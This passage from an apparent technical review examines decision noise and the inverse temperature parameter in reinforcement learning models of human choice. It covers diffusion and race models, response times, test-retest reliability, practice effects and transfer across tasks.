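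Repeating the same trials can test whether a person's departures from the ideal choice are random or systematic. Someone who follows a fixed rule, however odd, should make the same choices when the same sequence of events is repeated. Suppose a person departs from the ideal choice between two options on 20% of trials. Her two runs will agree on every trial if her departures are entirely systematic, but on only 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) if they are entirely random and equally likely on every trial.

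Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) did this in a task where people combined several tilted patterns to find the correct answer. In *Noise in Cognition*, a review of where such variability comes from, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that about two thirds of the noise was random and the rest systematic. The participants had not changed how they did the task between repetitions. Such a change would have looked like randomness.

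The same experiment varied the number of patterns to separate noise in the calculation from noise in the response. Calculation noise enters with each pattern, while response noise enters only once, however long the sequence. If each pattern adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation is 0.7 after two patterns and 1.4 after eight. Almost all departures from ideal performance behaved like calculation noise.

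A bandit task is harder to repeat exactly because what a participant sees depends on what she chooses, unless she is shown both payoffs. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) estimate that about 30% of the learning noise fitted to the 2019 reward-learning data is systematic, close to the third found with the tilted patterns. Both estimates come partly from the same laboratory, so independent replication would be useful.

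Even the remaining 70% may not be strictly random. Anything that differs between two runs of the same trials counts as random in such a test, including a passing thought. Findling and Wyart accept this and say the noise may partly reflect brain activity unrelated to the task. The distinction makes little difference for predicting choices from the task alone, but it could matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know why a patient group has a lower β.

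Variability in valuation also shows up where there is nothing to learn. Sanborn and colleagues review experiments in which people choose repeatedly between gambles with stated odds. When two gambles have similar expected values, people reverse their preference about a quarter of the time. One might explain this by softmax noise. But compare these two gambles:

- a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10
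- a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10

The first gamble is worth £5.50 on average and the second £4.50. Softmax applied to these averages predicts as many reversals here as between any other two gambles whose averages differ by £1. But people are rarely inconsistent when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. Two studies found inconsistency rates of 2.4% and 5.5%. Randomness in how people value money on each occasion would explain this, because anyone who prefers more money to less will rank the first gamble higher, however their valuation varies. People may instead notice that one gamble is better and skip the comparison of values, in which case the finding is only weak evidence about where the noise comes from.

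### Can learning noise be useful?

Findling and Wyart trained 50 small recurrent neural networks on two-armed bandits in which the better arm paid out on 95% of plays and the worse arm on 5%, with no changes during a game. They then froze the networks and tested them in games where the arms swapped places halfway through. Networks with random noise in their internal activity switched quickly, while networks that computed exactly had trouble leaving the arm that used to be good. The noisy networks became slower to switch when Findling and Wyart turned the noise off after training.

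Adding randomness at the output, by rewarding networks for less predictable choices, did not help Findling and Wyart's networks adapt to the swap. This is roughly like lowering β. Noise inside the calculation can push a network out of a settled state, and it did so most just after a surprising outcome. The noise in every unit had a constant size, yet a delta rule whose errors grow with the size of the update fitted the networks' choices best, as it does people's. Weber-like learning noise may therefore not need a special mechanism.

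Noise helped only in unfamiliar conditions. When Findling and Wyart trained networks on changing payoffs from the start, exact networks did about as well as noisy ones, and turning off the noise in the noisy networks improved their performance.

To compare the networks with people, they fitted the noisy delta rule to data from 198 participants in an online restless bandit. Participants with moderate learning noise earned the most, and those with the least noise did worse. The typical learning noise (ζ) was 0.37 for the whole group and 0.27 for the 50 best performers. It was 0.20 for the networks and 0.25 for the 29 people tested in the laboratory in 2019.

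This result is hard to reconcile with the 12% loss that Lee and colleagues calculated. They turned off the noise in a model where noise can only do harm. In such a model, the least noisy participants should earn the most, other things being equal, but in the online experiment they did not. Either the model leaves out some benefit of noise, or people with a low fitted ζ differ in some other way. For example, they may be slow learners, who make small updates and whose choices contain little information about how noisy those updates are. A comparison between people cannot show which explanation is correct.

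Sanborn and colleagues go further and propose that the mind needs randomness to reason at all. On their account, people consider one hypothesis after another, usually moving to a similar one and occasionally making a big jump, rather than calculating probabilities directly. Successive judgements would then resemble each other, and large deviations would be more common than under a bell curve. Sanborn and colleagues report both features in human judgements. The models of learning noise described above assume instead that each error is independent of the last and comes from a bell curve. Choices between two arms are a poor test of that assumption because very different noise distributions lead to almost the same choices. Tasks in which people give numerical estimates provide better evidence.

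## What do response times reveal about decision noise?

Response times show that β combines how strongly a difference in value drives a decision with how much evidence a person wants before choosing. Choices alone can't separate the two, so someone who hurries can look like someone who barely cares which option is better. Models fitted to both choices and response times can separate them, and in several tests they also estimated learning better. But these models need a roughly correct account of how a decision unfolds over time, and the most popular account has known faults in learning tasks.

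### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

That account is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. While a participant considers options A and B, a running total of evidence moves up when the latest evidence favours A and down when it favours B. She chooses A if the total reaches an upper threshold and B if it reaches a lower one. Because the evidence is noisy, the total wanders and sometimes reaches the wrong threshold. The basic model has four parameters:

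- The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards A's threshold (or towards B's, if v is negative).
- The threshold separation, a, is the distance between the thresholds. A wide separation means a cautious decision, which takes longer but is more often right.
- The starting point, z, is where the total begins. It is 0.5 if she starts midway, and higher if she leans towards A before considering the evidence.
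- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the options and pressing the button.

Pedersen, Frank and Biele (2016), in *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule in reinforcement learning*, connected this model to the delta rule by letting the learned values set the drift on each trial:

v = m[Q(A) − Q(B)]

Here m is the participant's sensitivity to value. A larger difference in value gives a faster drift, so she decides more quickly and more accurately.

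### Why β equals m × a

Suppose the total moves in small steps of size s, one every s² seconds. Its variance then grows by one per second, a common convention known as unit noise. Each step goes up with probability (1 + vs)/2 and down with probability (1 − vs)/2, so the average speed is v. If the total starts midway between the two thresholds, the participant chooses A once it has taken n more steps up than down, and B once it has taken n more down than up, where n = a/(2s).

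Now take any path that ends at A's threshold and reverse every step. The mirrored path ends at B's threshold after the same number of steps. The original has n more upward steps, so it is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of

[(1 + vs) / (1 − vs)]ⁿ

As the steps shrink, this factor approaches exp(2vs × a/(2s)), or exp(va). Every path to A has a mirror image that leads to B, and the factor is the same for every pair, so the odds of choosing A are exp(va). Putting in the drift gives

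P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ma[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

This is the two-option softmax with β = m × a. *Tutorial for analyzing instrumental learning data with the HDDMrl module*, which covers a widely used fitting program, also treats softmax and the diffusion process as equivalent for choice proportions.

The mean decision time, which excludes non-decision time, is

(a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The table applies both formulas to two options whose values differ by 0.4.

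| Sensitivity m | Separation a | β | Probability of the better option | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

When m is 2, widening the separation from 1.5 to 2.0 raises β from 3 to 4. The participant's values and learning have not changed, and she has only waited for more evidence. A researcher who saw only her choices might report that she had become more sensitive to reward or had stopped exploring. The three rows with a β of 3 show the opposite problem, because those participants would make the same choices on average even though one takes four times as long to decide as another.

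The diffusion model's choice probabilities match softmax only if evidence accumulation starts midway between the thresholds. If the values are equal but accumulation starts 60% of the way from B's threshold to A's (z = 0.6), the participant chooses A 60% of the time, and her choices of A are faster on average than her choices of B. A habit of repeating the last choice could shift the starting point toward that option in this way.

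Even with response times, a low m can mean either that value has a weak influence or that the evidence about it is noisy. If the noise has a variance of σ² per second instead of one, β becomes ma/σ². Multiplying m, a and σ by the same number changes neither choices nor times, so researchers fix σ.

### Slow errors

The factor exp(va) does not depend on how long a path is, so for a given difference in value, wrong choices should take as long as right ones. Learning noise would make wrong choices slower on average. If random errors in the stored values change the drift from trial to trial, most wrong choices come from trials on which the stored values are close together or reversed, and decisions between close values are slow.

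Late in learning, the median response time in the data Pedersen and colleagues analysed was 1.04 seconds for errors and 0.94 seconds for correct choices. Their Bayes factor for a difference was 1.78, which is very weak evidence. The comparison also pooled easy and hard pairs of options. Errors are more common on hard pairs, where choices are slower anyway, so we would expect a small gap even with exact learning.

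### How much the times add

When two options have equal values, the mean decision time is a²/4, whatever the participant's sensitivity or learning rate. Response times on the first trials of a task can therefore show how cautious the participant is, even though choices on those trials carry no information about α or β.

On later trials, response times help to measure the drift. If a and the non-decision time are known, the model's equations imply that a choice with its time gives sinh(L)/L times as much information about the drift as the choice alone, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine and L is the log-odds of choosing the better option. This ratio is about 1.2 when the participant picks the better option 73% of the time, 3.2 at 95%, and 11 at 99%. It rises because choices barely change once the participant nearly always picks the better option, while decisions keep getting faster as the difference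 in value grows. Response times should therefore help most with consistent choosers, whose β is hard to estimate from choices alone.

Response times don't remove the trade-off between α and β. After a single win the drift is αm, so the times depend only on a product, as the choices do. However, the times show more precisely how the drift grows over later trials.

Ballard and McClure estimated how many more participants a study needs when its model is fitted to choices alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the learning rate and some other measure, a researcher needs about 136 people, 60% more than the 85 given by the usual calculation. A correlation of 0.79 between true and recovered learning rates would require the same increase. Ballard and McClure then derived a Bayesian method that uses choices and response times together, and it recovered learning rates substantially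 better in both simulated and real data.

In simulations, combining response times with priors worked best. In real data, the priors interfered with the benefit of response times, possibly because the priors were wrong. Simulations favour priors because whoever writes the simulation knows which parameter values are plausible.

In the two-stage decision task, people make two successive choices. Researchers use it to estimate how much people plan ahead, using what they know about where each first choice leads, and how much they repeat choices that were rewarded. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) made the estimates of planning more reliable by adding response times through a diffusion model.

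### Fitting learning and diffusion together

Pedersen and colleagues tested their combined model on 17 adults with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who each did a learning task once on stimulant medication and once off it. The task used three pairs of Japanese characters. The better character in each pair brought a reward on 80%, 70% or 60% of trials, depending on the pair, and the other character brought one on the rest. The average session had 212 trials.

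They compared eight versions of the model by estimating how well each would predict a patient left out of the fitting. All eight did better than a diffusion model without learning. The best-ranked version had separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors, a constant m, and a threshold separation that could change during the session. It reproduced the spread of response times well but overestimated how much the patients learned about the 60:40 pair.

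The table gives the group averages, with β calculated from them as m × a.

| | Off medication | On medication |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity m | 1.86 | 3.57 |
| Threshold separation a | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Implied β | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Learning rate after positive prediction errors | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| Non-decision time (seconds) | 0.22 | 0.33 |

In a softmax fit to such parameters, β would double. In the combined model, most of the rise comes from sensitivity and a little from caution. However, the 95% interval for the change in m, −0.22 to 3.59, includes zero.

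The estimates of m and the positive learning rate were also negatively correlated, which suggests that part of the α–β trade-off remained. Their product hardly differed between sessions, at 0.106 off medication and 0.114 on it. Accuracy clearly improved on medication, but there is some doubt about whether sensitivity, learning or both changed.

To test parameter recovery, Pedersen and colleagues simulated 729 combinations of parameters, each with five people and 212 trials per person. Fitting the simulated data gave accurate group averages for sensitivity, the threshold parameters and non-decision time. But it underestimated the highest learning rates and overestimated the lowest, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences in learning rate between individuals.

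### When both options are good

In *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions*, Fontanesi, Gluth and colleagues (2019) varied both the difference in value between two options and their overall value. People became faster and more accurate as they learned, as the combined model predicts. They also decided faster when both options were good. A drift of m[Q(A) − Q(B)] can't produce this effect, because any value the options share cancels out. The model needs another change, such as a narrower threshold separation for attractive pairs. By the formula above, that would also lower β, so choices between two good options would be noisier than choices between two poor ones with the same difference in value.

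Miletić, Boag and colleagues (2021), in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, went further and concluded that the usual combination of learning and diffusion consistently misses crucial features of response times. They replaced the single total with a race. Each option has its own accumulator of evidence, and the participant chooses the option whose accumulator reaches the threshold first. With two options, the average speed of A's accumulator is

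V₀ + w₁[Q(A) − Q(B)] + w₂[Q(A) + Q(B)]

V₀ is an urgency term that pushes every accumulator forward regardless of value, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The sum in the last bracket speeds up decisions between good options.

In this race model, β is no longer exactly m × a. More urgency makes both accumulators finish sooner, which leaves less time for the difference in value to overcome the noise. A softmax fit would then give a lower β. So β still mixes several quantities here, although not the same ones.

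Researchers still use the diffusion version. *Sex-biased computations underlying differential set shift performance in mice* (2026) uses it to test which parameters differ between male and female mice when the rule for earning a reward changes. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) applies it to people making two-stage decisions for themselves and for others. Differences in m or a in such studies can be trusted only to the extent that the assumption that a single total drives the choice can be.

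### More than two options

A model with a single total and two thresholds can describe choices between only two options, so it can't be applied to the four-armed bandits in many of the comparisons above. Race models can describe any number of options. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a race model for Collins and Frank's picture task, which has three buttons and two to five pictures in a block. The analysis focused on 87 healthy people and 67 people with schizophrenia.

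Each accumulator in this model rises in a straight line, and the randomness comes from trial-to-trial differences in its starting point and speed. The model still uses softmax, with a high β, to turn small differences in learned value into accumulator speeds.

Fitting choices alone gave a higher learning rate than fitting choices and response times together. To check which was right, the researchers simulated data from the joint model, and the choice-only fit again overestimated the learning rate. That test favours the joint model because the joint model generated the data. In a fairer comparison, the researchers fitted each model to data simulated from that same model. The joint model still recovered the learning rate better (p = 0.007), even though it had more parameters to estimate.

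Response times reveal an error in the choice-only estimate, because its higher learning rate made simulated responses speed up too much over the later trials of blocks with many pictures, where people rely less on working memory. The choice-only model still reproduced the groups' accuracy curves during learning, so those curves alone would not have revealed the error. The error was also visible in the later test phase, where the model predicted too many correct answers.

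In the joint fits, people also raised their thresholds when a block contained more pictures. Participants saw all the pictures before the block began, and they were already slower on the first trials of large blocks, before they could have learned anything from feedback. Greater caution explains this well, though people may also need longer to recognise one picture among five. If β reflects caution here as it does in the diffusion model, it will depend on how hard people expect a block to be.

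### When the threshold moves

In the models with a fixed threshold, a participant needs as much evidence to respond after five seconds as after half a second. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* (Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget, 2016) showed that the best strategy for choosing between rewards requires thresholds that move closer together during the decision. The mirror-image argument still applies at each moment, so for a response at time t, β is m times the separation at that time. Slow decisions between the same two options are then noisier than fast ones, so a single β cannot describe them all.

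Monkeys provide some evidence for such thresholds. In *Learning decouples accuracy and reaction time for rapid decisions*, three macaques learned the order of seven pictures and answered with eye movements. Their accuracy reached 80–90% within 200–300 trials, but their response times hardly changed. With a fixed threshold, a rise from 50% to 85% correct should shorten the mean decision time by 19%. The model fitted the data when the drift increased with learning and the thresholds moved together within each trial. The expected 19% reduction might amount to only a few hundredths of a second, since much of an eye movement's response time may be non-decision time.

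### Slow tasks and stray responses

*Lessons learned from an fMRI-guided rTMS study*, a brain-stimulation experiment, notes that diffusion models have worked best for simple decisions that take less than a second. Someone who spends ten seconds on a choice may compare the options several times, recall earlier outcomes or think about something else. A model with one drift and one threshold can't represent that sequence, even if it fits the person's average response time well. *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* (Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative in which the participant samples possible actions before settling on one, so response times reflect uncertainty during planning.

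Attention may also vary during a session. *Joint Modeling For Learning Decision-making Dynamics In Behavioral Experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) combines learning and diffusion models with a hidden Markov model to allow for participants switching between strategies. If a model leaves out this switching, a few inattentive stretches could change its estimates of sensitivity and caution for the whole session.

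Very fast responses can distort the fit because the model gives zero probability to any response quicker than the non-decision time. One accidental press at 0.15 seconds therefore forces the estimate of non-decision time below 0.15 seconds. If the true value is 0.3 seconds, the fit has to count at least 0.15 seconds of non-decision time in every other response as decision time. When the two options have equal values, matching the mean response time would then require raising the boundary separation a from 1.5 to about 1.7.

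Researchers therefore discard suspicious trials, but by different rules. Pedersen and colleagues dropped responses under 0.2 seconds, which were 1.5% of the data. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* excludes the fastest 5% of each participant's trials. *The catecholamine precursor Tyrosine reduces autonomic arousal and decreases decision thresholds* drops the fastest and slowest 1% of trials across the group, then the fastest and slowest 2.5% for each participant. The last two papers report effects on the threshold, the parameter that stray fast responses distort, so it would be useful to check whether their results hold under other cut-offs.

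Online experiments add timing errors, but most of these should matter little. A constant delay in a keyboard or browser becomes part of the non-decision time and leaves m and a unchanged. Random variation of 0.02 seconds is small compared with the standard deviation of decision times, which is 0.46 seconds when a is 1.5 and the values are equal. Interruptions are more serious. If a participant looks away for three seconds to read a message, the model cannot separate those seconds from the decision, which then appears unusually long.

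## Is a fitted inverse temperature stable over time?

The inverse temperature β fitted to one session of a learning task is only moderately stable. When researchers retest the same people one to five weeks later and fit β with hierarchical methods, the intraclass correlation is mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. Maximum likelihood fits usually give a lower correlation, sometimes close to zero. Some of this instability is measurement error and some is real change. The clearest real change comes from practice, which tends to raise β when people repeat a task.

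### How low reliability hides relationships

Suppose that β and a questionnaire score for anxiety truly correlate at 0.30. Random error in β adds to its variance but not to its covariance with anxiety, so the correlation a researcher observes is smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of β × reliability of the questionnaire)

If the reliability of β is 0.42 and that of the other measure is 0.80, a true correlation of 0.30 is observed as 0.17. A study then needs about 260 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 85 if the observed correlation were 0.30. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.58. If the reliability of β is 0.08, the true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.08, and the study needs nearly 1,400 people.

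The formula counts any real change in β between sessions as error, which is right for a researcher studying lasting traits. But if some participants are tired when tested, and tiredness lowers β and raises anxiety scores, the two measures can correlate in that session even though neither is stable. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* therefore cautions that low stability doesn't rule out relationships between measures from the same session, or detectable differences between groups such as patients and controls.

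### The same people five weeks later

That study tested two samples online, each twice, five weeks apart. One sample of 69 people did a 160-trial bandit task, choosing one picture from each pair to win money in some blocks and to avoid losing it in others. The other sample, of 47 people, did a 250-trial reversal learning task. The table gives the ICCs for a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The last column comes from 100 simulated people whose parameters were the same in both sessions, so it shows how high the ICC could be if the estimates differed only because of chance in the choices and rewards.

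| Task and parameter | Maximum likelihood | MAP | Hierarchical | Hierarchical, simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, β | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Bandit, α for gains | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Bandit, α for losses | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Reversal, β | about 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Reversal, α for gains | 0.10 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Reversal, α for losses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

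The stability of β depended more on the fitting method than on the task. The maximum likelihood search could return any β between 0 and 20, and a few estimates that approached 20 in only one of the two sessions may have been enough to eliminate the correlation. With priors or hierarchical fitting, which limit such extreme estimates, β was more stable than either learning rate, and the learning rate for gains on the reversal task was not stable at all.

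Dividing the ICC for β by the simulated ceiling gives a rough idea of how much people really changed. The result is 0.52 on the bandit and 0.68 on the reversal task. If the simulations capture all the measurement error, lasting differences between people account for about half of the true variation in β on the bandit and about two thirds on the reversal task, and real change over the five weeks accounts for the rest. The study draws a similar conclusion, attributing the gap to unstable learning strategies.

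But these ceilings are a best case, because the simulated people followed the model perfectly. A few careless choices, like those in Guo and colleagues' simulations, would lower the ceilings, and the share of real change would be smaller.

The samples are also too small for a firm comparison of the two tasks. Treating the ICCs as ordinary correlations gives 95% intervals of about 0.20 to 0.60 for the bandit and 0.39 to 0.76 for the reversal task. In a second model, which also partly updates the value of the unchosen option, the hierarchical ICCs for β were similar, at 0.46 and 0.53.

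Simple measures of behaviour were about as reliable as β. The rate at which people repeated a choice after a win had an ICC of 0.53 on the bandit task and 0.62 on the reversal task. The same people were more consistent on a short personality questionnaire, whose five scales had ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason the task measures were less reliable.

### Is β or the learning rate more stable?

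Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, found the opposite order. Their 50 participants played a restless four-armed bandit for 200 trials and returned two weeks later. Each choice could bring a reward, a punishment, both or neither. The model had a learning rate and a sensitivity for each kind of outcome, and the sensitivities took the place of β. When the sessions were fitted separately, the ICC was 0.52 for reward sensitivity and 0.45 for punishment sensitivity, compared with 0.60 and 0.63 for the two learning rates. The 95% interval for reward sensitivity, 0.26 to 0.70, includes all of these values, so the order could easily be due to chance.

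The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the lapse rate was 0.01. Fitting recovered this parameter poorly from simulated data. It also hardly varied between people in the first session, which keeps an ICC low even when the measurement is precise. Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest replacing the lapse rate with a constant.

Each person's parameters from the first session also predicted her choices in the second, two weeks later, better than chance. The average probability given to her actual choice was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing among four arms. Her own parameters predicted her choices better than other participants' parameters did, but not significantly better than the group average.

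The same people did a gambling task with stated odds, which required no learning, and β had an ICC of 0.80. This could mean that β is a stable trait which learning tasks measure badly, since any error in the model of learning also affects β. However, the experimenters had adjusted the gambles to each person's preferences, which puts many choices near indifference, where they are most informative. Earlier gambling studies without this adjustment found correlations of about 0.30 to 0.60 for β, no higher than in learning tasks.

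### How many people a reliability study needs

An ICC can be low for three reasons: people differ little from each other, they change between sessions, or the measurement is imprecise. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* tried to separate these in 40 people who did a reversal task twice, a week apart. Across its fitting methods, reliability for β ranged from −0.03 to 0.64. Its best model instead used separate reward sensitivities for wins and losses, and these were good to excellent by the usual labels, which begin at 0.60 and 0.75. (The labels vary. Mkrtchian and colleagues call an ICC of 0.45 "fair", while *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* counts anything below 0.5 as "poor".)

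Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, repeated this analysis with 150 people who did a similar task twice, about 12 days apart, and got much the same results. In the best model with sensitivities, hierarchical estimates again had good to excellent reliability. In the best model with β, the reliability of hierarchical estimates ranged from poor to good, and that of maximum likelihood estimates was poor.

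β and a reward sensitivity are interchangeable in the simplest model, but the two winning models also differ in their other parameters. The one with sensitivities has three parameters, including a single learning rate. The one with β has five: separate temperatures and learning rates for wins and losses, and a weight for updating the unchosen option. Estimating five parameters from 150 choices leaves less information about each, which would be enough to lower their reliability.

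Williams and colleagues then asked how many people are needed to measure reliability. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets that resembled theirs and tracked how the shares of variance changed as they added people. For a typical parameter of the best model, the share due to differences between people settled within 0.05 of its final value by 68 people in 80% of the simulations, and by 124 people in 95% of them. Simple measures such as accuracy needed 167 people even for the 80% standard. The studies with 40, 47 and 50 people therefore can't establish whether the reliability of β is nearer 0.45 or 0.60.

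But larger samples don't make the estimates more reliable. Kalender, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility*, tested 179 adults, some with psychotic disorders, on a two-armed bandit with reversals. They fitted a regression of choice strategies and a hidden Markov model, neither of which gives a β in the usual sense. ICCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for the model parameters and from 0.24 to 0.54 for simple measures of behaviour. Practice did not explain these modest values.

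### Fitting both sessions together

An ordinary hierarchical fit of two sessions estimates a group average and spread for each session separately. A joint fit also estimates the correlation between people's β in the first session and their β in the second. It estimates this correlation and the individual values together, from everyone's choices. If the correlation is high, a precise estimate of a person's β in one session helps to narrow an imprecise estimate in the other.

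When Mkrtchian and colleagues did this, the reliability of reward sensitivity rose from 0.52 to 0.68 and that of the punishment learning rate from 0.63 to 0.85. The reliability of the lapse rate stayed at −0.01, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.68, because the method can't add information that the choices don't contain. Pike and colleagues (2026) report a rise in mean reliability from 0.43 to 0.64. The benefit was less consistent in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, where the ICC for β rose from 0.53 to 0.59 on the reversal task but fell from 0.46 to 0.43 on the bandit task.

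The worry is that joint fitting makes the two sessions agree by construction. Suppose people's true values of β correlate at 0.5 between sessions, and half of the variance in each session's raw estimates is error. The raw estimates will correlate at only 0.25. Now suppose a joint fit has correctly learned these figures and everything follows a bell curve. Its estimate of how far a person's β lies from the average in session 1 is then

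0.47 × (her raw deviation in session 1) + 0.13 × (her raw deviation in session 2)

with the two weights swapped for session 2. Each estimate now contains part of the other, and they correlate at 0.69, which is higher than the true 0.5. A researcher who takes the individual estimates out of a joint fit and correlates them will therefore overstate how stable people are.

The correlation estimated inside the model doesn't have this problem, because it allows for the uncertainty in each person's values. In the example, it should be near 0.5. Mkrtchian and colleagues reported this correlation for that reason.

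Still, the internal correlation describes people's underlying β after the model has removed measurement error, not the estimate a clinic or laboratory would get from testing someone once. The lower figure, such as 0.52 for reward sensitivity, is the one needed to calculate how strongly a single-session β can correlate with symptoms. Putting 0.68 into the attenuation formula instead would make a planned study too small.

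### Practice raises β

The largest practice effect comes from Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*. In their online game, 103 people decided whether to repair each of eight types of robot by pressing a key or doing nothing. They learned from the points they won or lost, and repeated the game after 3, 14 and 28 days. The model had one β for rewards and another for punishments, which Zorowitz and colleagues call outcome sensitivities. Both βs nearly tripled between the first session and day 3, then levelled off. Tripling β would raise a 73% chance of choosing the better response to 95%, if the values of the two responses stayed the same.

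Every robot that needed repair had a counterpart that didn't, so anyone who worked this out could solve part of the game by elimination. The delta rule can't represent this strategy, and fitting it to the resulting near-perfect choices gives a high β. The threefold rise in β therefore probably doesn't mean that people became three times as sensitive to points. The fitted learning rate for rewards also fell as β rose, so some of the increase may reflect the familiar trade-off between the two parameters.

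Despite this shift, people kept almost the same order. The average rank correlation between sessions was 0.90 for reward sensitivity and 0.97 for punishment sensitivity. A change that affects everyone equally doesn't lower a rank correlation. It also doesn't lower the ICC in this study, because the model gave each session its own group average. It does lower an absolute-agreement ICC, which would fall from 1 to 0.67 if everyone's β rose by one standard deviation and there was no measurement error. The model also estimated each person's sessions jointly, as a part common to both plus a part that differed, so some of the agreement may come from the pooling described above.

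In a second experiment, Zorowitz and colleagues used 24 robots, showed each one only 8 to 12 times, and stopped pairing them. The practice effect on both sensitivities was much smaller but didn't disappear. People's rank order remained stable, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.95.

Other tasks show milder practice effects. Among the 150 people whom Williams and colleagues tested, average sensitivity to wins rose from 2.05 to 2.51, a little under half a standard deviation. Sensitivity to losses and the learning rate α barely changed, so a trade-off with α probably doesn't explain the rise. Mkrtchian and colleagues found a rise of similar size in reward sensitivity, but it was no longer significant when they fitted both sessions under a single group distribution. A shared distribution can hide a real change between sessions, just as it can shrink a real difference between groups, but it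 can also remove a false change.

A practice effect of this size matters most in treatment studies. If researchers measure β before and after a course of medication without a comparison group, they could mistake the effect of repeating the task for an effect of the drug. Both Mkrtchian and colleagues and Zorowitz and colleagues suggest a preliminary session, so that the fastest change happens before the measurements begin.

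### Testing people many times

One preliminary session may not be enough to get a stable β. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023), 384 people played a game on their phones or computers in which they chose between two drugs to fight a virus. Each run had 150 choices, and people could play up to 31 runs at least two hours apart, which gave 9,729 usable runs. β (here called reward sensitivity) and people's winnings both rose over the runs, so people were getting better at the game. Estimates of β from early runs agreed less well with a person's average over their other runs than estimates from later runs did, and this agreement levelled off only after about seven runs.

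The ICC of β for a single run was about 0.34, from maximum likelihood fits to each run separately. The formula for the reliability of an average of k runs is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

which gives 0.72 for five runs and 0.84 for ten, if the errors in different runs are unrelated. So people do seem to differ lastingly in β on this task. A single run of 150 choices, which is a typical length for a laboratory session, measures that difference badly.

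Before every run, the players also rated how they felt. The ICC was 0.30 for alertness, 0.40 for happiness and 0.46 for stress, so β was about as stable as these ratings. This doesn't mean that β follows mood, because a single rating and a parameter fitted to 150 choices can have the same ICC for different reasons. Neuser and colleagues did not test in this study whether β and mood change together.

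There is little direct evidence on how mood affects β. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* reports that, in a bandit task, people who felt more stressed had a higher learning rate for losses and happier people had a lower one. Neither effect appeared in the reversal task or when the parameters were estimated by maximum likelihood, and the analysis covered the learning rates but not β.

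Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, addressed the problem by testing people repeatedly. According to the review *Increasing the Construct Validity of Computational Phenotypes of Mental Illness*, healthy participants did seven tasks every week for three months, including a two-armed bandit, and filled in questionnaires about their emotions. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) were mixed, and some of the variation over time followed learning and mood. With only two sessions, a researcher can't tell this kind of systematic change from random error.

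Fatigue is harder to separate from measurement error. If everyone tires equally during a session, the average β may fall without changing how people rank. If some people arrive exhausted on one day and rested on the other, the ranking changes and the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls, as it would from measurement error. Comparing the two halves of each session would help, because tiredness that lasts all day affects both halves similarly, while random error varies between them. If the halves agree much better than the two days do, people probably changed between days.

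## Does a temperature fitted in one task predict behaviour in another?

A β fitted in one task only weakly predicts behaviour in another. The same people can have a β of about 3 in one learning task and about 10 in another. People who choose noisily in one task tend to do so in others, but most correlations between tasks are below 0.5 and some are close to zero. It is uncertain what these correlations reflect, though general ability and engagement explain them better than a trait specific to choosing does.

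### Same value or same rank

Suppose three people have βs of 2, 3 and 5 in one task and 6, 9 and 15 in another. Everyone's β changes, but their order stays the same and the correlation between the two tasks is perfect. A researcher could use the order from the first task to identify who chooses more noisily in the second, but would need the second task's β values to predict the choices themselves.

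Fitted temperatures are comparable across two tasks only if both use the same reward scale. A difference in scale that applies to every subject does not change how subjects rank by temperature, which is one reason to expect ranks to transfer better than the temperatures themselves.

### The same people in three learning tasks

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 on three tasks in a single session, and compared the tasks in the 247 who completed all three to an acceptable standard. In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. In the reversal task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other was always empty, until they swapped without warning.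 The third task was Collins and Frank's picture task.

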